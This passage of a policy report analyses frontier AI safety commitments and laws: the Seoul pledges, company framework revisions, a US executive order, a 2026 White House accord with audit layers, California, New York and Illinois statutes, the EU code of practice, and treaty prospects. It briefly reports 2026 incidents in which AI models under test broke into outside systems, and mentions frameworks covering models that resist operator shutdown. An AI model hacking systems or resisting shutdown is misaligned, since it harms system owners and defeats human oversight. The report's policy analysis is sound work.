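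Vague terms also make individual disputes hard to settle. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. In an open letter that August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March release experimental, denied breaking them. The Seoul text does not specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment, or how soon after a release a company should tell the public about its tests.

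xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework on the day of the deadline, but it applied only to models not yet in development. The company promised a revised version within three months and released it in August 2025, about three months late. Critics noticed, but xAI faced no other visible consequences.

### Revisions to the frameworks

Companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly, which the Seoul text allows as long as they are open about it. Some revisions widened the coverage. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

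Other revisions made a company's restraint depend on what its competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision and to keep its own safeguards stronger than its rival's. The same revision dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

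Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its first policy, published in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version replaced this with plans and regular risk reports, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on.

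Kaplan's argument is serious, because a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But the Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model had no exception for competition, and all the main competitors had signed it. The revisions suggest that the signatories did not trust one another to keep their most important promise. A law that bound all of them would answer Kaplan's objection better than any voluntary text could.

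### Voluntary access before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, and calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before deployment.

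The final text was weaker than the first version. The president postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because the order might hurt American competitiveness. The review period then shrank from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also expressly does not authorize licensing or permit requirements for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. If the government finds a serious problem during the 30 days, the order gives it no power to stop the release.

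Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates for AI regulation, asked the president on 9 September to release it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what participating companies promise, so they cannot score compliance even as roughly as Wang and her colleagues did.

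Companies may find it hard to refuse access, even though the order makes it voluntary. The government is a large customer of theirs and controls exports of the chips they depend on, and in 2026 it delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The third set of promises followed a run of incidents in which AI models under test broke into outside systems. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the president called it "morally binding", which in legal terms means voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier sets of commitments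 but did not sign this one.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company undertakes to set up four layers:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
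2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same question.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the first three.

This is the standard structure of financial control in a large company. It is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who does what, but less specific than the Seoul commitments about danger, because it contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve a control that reliably flags attempts to reach government networks and nothing else, even while the model attacks hospitals.

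The auditor reports to the board, and the published text does not require anyone to release the findings. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but financial auditing had the same problem. American accounting firms largely regulated themselves until Enron collapsed, after which Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect them.

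The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and the table in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* give the same schedule:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
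| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to convene the board committee to check compliance |

A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are the most important item, but they are internal, and it is unclear whether the six companies will share them. The accord provides for regular meetings to update safety standards, so the standards may converge.

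A company that breaks a safety pledge can still face legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company that breaks its own published privacy policy as deceiving consumers, and it could treat a broken safety pledge the same way if it knew about the breach.

### California, New York and Illinois

California began with a stronger bill than the one it enacted. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

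SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

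New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The bill passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended law drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is still shorter than California's.

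Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has disclosure rules similar to California's and adds the audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. The accord's auditors will have been at work for about a year by then.

California passed SB 53 even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, which does not fit easily with the explanation that home governments protect their own companies. But the law placed only a small burden on these companies. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, partly because it would formalise practices that leading developers already followed. Governors were unwilling to sign the two strictest proposals, SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, as written.

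SB 53 also made it illegal in California for a large developer to break its own published framework, so a specific promise is now riskier to make than a vague one. Codex food standards went through a similar change after 1995. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The company blamed competition, and no evidence contradicts that, but any company's lawyers would now have reason to prefer softer wording.

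### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act did not start from company promises. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

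The Act states these duties in a few sentences, and a code of practice drafted by independent experts gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this some other way. The chapter on safety and security requires signatories to write a framework that defines risk levels in advance, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and in most cases use outside evaluators. Its deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

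OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code after its publication in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta was still bound by the Act, so the code is voluntary in a narrower sense than the accord, which companies can decline to join without legal consequences.

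The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which none of the three American states can do.

### Which promises became duties

| Voluntary promise | Legal duty | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds (Seoul) | California, New York, Illinois; in the EU through the code | State laws let each company choose its thresholds |
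| Publish what models can and cannot do (2023) | California, through a report with each new frontier model; EU documentation rules | Most EU documentation goes to regulators and business customers, not the public |
| Test before release, partly with outsiders (2023) | EU | California requires a company only to disclose whether it used outside testers |
| Share information about risks (2023) | Incident reports in the EU and all three states | No duty to tell other companies |
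| Protect model weights (2023) | EU; in California the framework must describe the protection | No minimum standard in California |
| Withhold a model whose risks stay too high (Seoul) | EU, through the code and the Commission's power to restrict models | No state ban; New York removed one |
| Hire an outside auditor (2026) | Illinois, from 2028 | No such duty in California |
| Give the government access before release (2026) | None | The order disclaims any licensing power |
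| Research on society's risks and challenges (2023) | None | Too vague to enforce |

American states have mostly turned companies' promises to disclose into law and left their promises of restraint voluntary. The EU has gone further, but companies may decline to sign the code that contains its detailed rules.

### Whether the promises helped or delayed the laws

The best evidence that voluntary commitments lay the groundwork for law is in SB 53. Its findings state that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. California's legislators took a practice that the Seoul commitments had spread and made it compulsory. They could copy its vocabulary, and companies that already complied had little reason to oppose the bill.

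A law that companies accept because it requires what they already do has limited depth, but it still matters for latecomers like xAI and makes it harder for the other companies to stop these practices. Regulators can also build on it, as Illinois did by adding audits. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary federal testing framework could likewise provide a foundation for more substantial oversight.

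There is also documentary support for the opposing claim, that companies and governments use voluntary texts to delay or prevent legislation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups to protect, proposed that the EU rely on codes of conduct for the most capable models instead of binding duties, with no penalties at first. The proposal failed because the European Parliament, which had a veto, resisted it, and the duties stayed in the AI Act.

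No federal institution in Washington has made the companies' safety commitments binding. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional caucus on AI, criticised Executive Order 14409 because companies could still release powerful models under it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration has also tried to remove state rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly" burden of differing state laws. A White House policy framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily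 override some state laws while setting up a federal system.

If Congress overrode the state laws without an equivalent replacement, the accord would be the main constraint on American developers, and a voluntary text would have replaced binding laws. That has not happened, and the bipartisan draft would at least create federal rules. Supporters of self-regulation would not see the accord as a loss in any case. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but accepts that it leaves questions open.

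Congress might have passed no law even without the voluntary commitments, since it has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. The record supports the narrower claim that the commitments helped legislators who already wanted a law and gave an alternative to officials who did not. The companies' expectations have also changed. In 2023 they described their commitments as lasting until regulation arrived, but in the accord they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and set no date.

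## What the record predicts for frontier AI safety commitments

No global body is preparing to turn the companies' promises into law, and the history of earlier technologies suggests that none will soon. The argument has three premises:

1. Intergovernmental bodies have issued voluntary texts on a technology when the states with the most to lose could refuse a binding one, the costs fell on those states' own companies, and refusing or cheating carried little penalty.
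2. These conditions hold for frontier AI.
3. Nothing now in view is strong enough to offset them.

If intergovernmental bodies continue to retreat from binding outputs, global bodies will issue reports and declarations on frontier AI, and binding rules will come first from individual countries, American states and regional bodies such as the European Union.

The prediction about national and regional rules has mostly come true already, because the EU and California have laws in force, so it fits the argument but can't test it. Only the claim about global bodies could still turn out wrong.

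### How the choice of cases affects the conclusion

The cases behind the argument are not a random sample. Scholars write at length about negotiations that collapse or disappoint, such as Copenhagen, Dubai and the UN code for multinationals. Few study treaties on air routes or double taxation, though governments have registered tens of thousands of treaties with the UN, most of them between two states.

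Suppose 40 of every 100 negotiations on new technologies end in binding rules, and historians write about 20% of those but 60% of the rest. These proportions are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones, but under them a reader would find 8 binding outcomes among 44 accounts, or 18%, when the true rate is 40%.

The six cases in which governments did agree on rules have the opposite bias, so a fair test needs failures that had the same advantages. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is one such failure. Only one country had the atomic bomb, Hiroshima had shocked the world, and the plan included inspections and penalties that no state could veto. It failed because the two leading powers did not trust each other, which is a bad precedent for AI.

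The record therefore supports only a weaker form of the first premise. The conditions have often accompanied voluntary texts, but the record does not show how often, or which condition matters most.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

| Explanation for voluntary texts | Evidence that it applies to frontier AI | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The least willing state can block | The United States rejects global AI rules | The UN General Assembly can vote, and summit hosts can go ahead without a country |
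| Ratification is hard | A treaty would need 67 American senators | China has no similar hurdle, and presidents can accept some agreements alone |
| Governments want to limit losses and keep rules flexible | Thresholds date quickly | Severe harm is a reason to prefer binding rules |
| Home states protect their companies | The leading developers are American and Chinese | California regulates companies based there |
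| The science is unsettled | The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" | Climate targets became softer as the evidence became stronger |

The home-state explanation fits best. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have none. In the worked example on consensus, a strict treaty did less than a weak universal one once the states outside it held more than five-sixths of the technology. If both the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, the states outside it would probably hold more than that share, though data-centre share is only a rough proxy for share of frontier models.

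American opposition to binding AI rules may outlast Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The Biden administration, which was much friendlier to international agreements, also refused binding rules for companies in the Council of Europe treaty. A different president after January 2029 might sign more declarations but still not accept a treaty with binding rules for companies.

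China's position is harder to judge. Xi called for safety coordination at the same meeting, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report written mainly by Chinese institutions, proposes a framework centred on the UN. But a government can safely support a strict rule if it expects another government to block it. China voted in 2014 to start talks on a treaty covering multinational companies, and by 2020 it was rejecting the draft.

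Formal vetoes are less of an obstacle here than they were for autonomous weapons, because most AI forums don't need everyone's consent. But the United States and China each have a practical veto, since either can stay out and keep a large part of the industry outside the agreement.

### What could offset them

Belfield counts five to ten companies that international rules on frontier AI would need to cover. Having few producers also helped the ozone treaty, but CFC makers could expect to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable product to sell, because the substitute for a dangerous model is a safe one and nobody can yet certify a model as safe.

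Because few companies make advanced chips, withholding them would strongly penalize states that refuse to join a treaty, but the United States already restricts exports to its main rival, China. It tightened those restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions among the threats to the détente. Access to chips can reward China for joining a treaty only if the United States is willing to grant it.

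The U.S. and Chinese governments' response to the security incidents of 2026 is the best evidence against the prediction. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At that meeting they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that they expected to compare methods of testing models before release. In Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved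 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Two states can set up an AI alert channel without a UN mandate, a consensus rule or a Senate vote. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow created their hotline through a memorandum that the United States treated as an executive agreement, and an AI channel could take the same form. So far, though, public accounts describe only an understanding between leaders. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Like the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents, the channel concerns what governments tell each other after something goes wrong and doesn't limit what companies build.

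Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on the payoffs and on trust. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 8, racing while the other holds back at 6, both racing at 3, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a government believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 8*p* from restraint and 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 60%. If racing while the other holds back were worth 9 instead of 6, racing would be better at any *p*.

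Verification could raise *p*, but it is the weakest part of the case for a treaty. Belfield describes a method in which an inspector sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns nothing else about the work, which should make the method easier to accept. Both governments would still have to declare their data centres and admit inspectors, and neither has offered to.

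Public pressure has so far moved the G7 to act on children's safety but not on frontier models.

On balance, the third premise holds for a treaty that limits development, but it is doubtful for a narrow agreement on reporting incidents, where the duties are small and neither government would need much verification.

### How fast governments and AI are moving

Governments took thirteen years to agree on a mandate to draft a text on autonomous weapons, but other negotiations have been much faster. The last column shows when a process that began in January 2027 would finish at the pace of each negotiation.

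| Process | From | To | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Adoption, September 1986 | 5 months | June 2027 |
| Ozone | Vienna convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2½ years | July 2029 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Feasibility study, December 2020 | Opening for signature, September 2024 | 3¾ years | October 2030 |
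| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties on general-purpose models, August 2025 | 4⅓ years | May 2031 |
| Autonomous weapons | First discussion, 2013 | Mandate to draft, November 2026 | 13 years | January 2040 |

None of the dates for the treaties includes the time needed for ratification.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, a negotiation would have to be as fast as the one after Chernobyl to finish in time.

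Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. One estimate with a wide range therefore changed their forecast substantially, and they describe their analysis of the earlier model's errors as highly preliminary. Simpler extrapolations in the same article mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

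The AI 2027 scenario predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

An error of a few years in the capability's arrival date would not change the comparison much. If the capability arrives in 2030, a treaty negotiated at the pace of the ozone talks would be ready, but one negotiated at the Council of Europe's pace would probably be late. Both estimates assume that governments start in January 2027, and no such negotiation is scheduled.

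### Proposals for binding agreements

Most proposals for a treaty start from a threshold of computing power, measured by the number of operations used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review these proposals and add their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models, security and management of developers above the threshold, and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments would only have to agree on what to do if an audit showed that frontier AI was too dangerous, without having to agree now that it is.

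This is an attractive way around the dispute about risk, but it needs a test that both sides will accept even when the result is unwelcome. Scholefield and colleagues concede that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and that Britain's AI institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still not help a novice build a weapon. A government whose company faced a pause could dispute almost any finding. Righetti suggests more decisive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with access to the model get further than novices without it.

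The other proposals have different weaknesses:

| Proposal | What it would require | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Global cap on computing power (Miotti and Wasil) | Regulation above 10²¹ operations, with the threshold reviewed every year | GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20,000 times as much |
| Joint international laboratory (Bilge) | Training above 10²³ operations only in the laboratory, and none above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | It would forbid every model that California's frontier law covers |
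| International AI agency with chip controls (Belfield) | Certified national regulation as a condition for importing advanced chips | China is the state it most needs and has the most reason to build its own chips |
| UN roadmap with annexes (Camelli and de Mooij) | A framework instrument, including a shared way to evaluate frontier models | The UN Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate and no new money from the regular budget |
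| Industry-wide pause, then a treaty (Lifland and colleagues) | Companies stop or slow down first | A company that doubts its rivals will not stop, as Anthropic's revised policy shows |

Any fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ two years later and fall below a threshold set at 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold every year would cover that model, along with many harmless ones. A voting procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would allow such changes.

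The proposals with the strictest limits are the least likely to attract the two states that matter most. Belfield thinks institutions like those he describes may take years or decades to build. That is realistic judging by the nuclear regime he models them on, but very slow compared with the forecasts above.

### Tests in 2027

Governments will meet several times in 2027, and if this report's argument is right, the results will be voluntary. The probabilities below are rough judgements based on the cases.

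| Date | Event | Expected result | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and August–September | Expert meetings on autonomous weapons | A draft that leaves its legal status open (95%) | Consensus on writing a binding protocol |
| 3–4 May, New York | Second UN Dialogue on AI Governance | A summary or voluntary "common understandings" (97%) | Broad support, including from Washington and Beijing, for opening treaty talks |
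| 2027, Geneva | AI summit | A voluntary declaration (97%) | A text with legal duties on frontier models |
| By 31 December | US–China dialogue | No legally binding agreement (90%) | A binding duty to report incidents or admit inspectors |

Most of these predictions are easy. Governments conclude few global treaties in any year, so someone who knew nothing about AI would also predict no global AI treaty in 2027. The details of the meetings will be more informative.

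The weapons experts don't have to report until 2028, so agreement on a protocol next year would be a surprise under almost any theory. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November conference, told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Russia, the least willing state, reportedly objected to the word "prohibitions" in the mandate. If the September draft contains a list of prohibited weapons that Russia has accepted, Russia will have moved further than the argument predicts.

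EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the May Dialogue. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests they use the UN panel's findings to organise the consultations. A text that named specific dangerous capabilities would go further than the first summary, even without legal force.

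Three developments would change the odds:

- **A disaster.** If an AI system killed many people or shut down essential services in several countries, the chance of a binding agreement on reporting incidents within a year might rise to about 25%. The chance of one that limits development would stay near 5%, because the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima led to few burdensome duties.
- **A binding US–China alert agreement.** Other governments would probably ask to join it or copy it. It would be the most likely route to a wider treaty, and that treaty would probably begin with notification.
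- **A federal law that overrides the American states' rules without replacing them.** The EU would then be the main source of binding duties on frontier developers, and the forecast about national rules would look too optimistic.

The Council of Europe convention has about an even chance of entering into force by the end of 2027, since it needs four more ratifications. Its entry into force would fit the prediction, because the convention comes from a regional body.

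A treaty adopted through a global body before the end of 2030 would most clearly refute the prediction if it required the United States and China to limit or inspect frontier development. A binding agreement between those two alone would be weaker evidence against the prediction, but it would show that the argument gives too much weight to large organisations. The prediction could also fail if governments let the UN Dialogue lapse after May and ended the scientific panel, because they would then not be producing even the voluntary reports.
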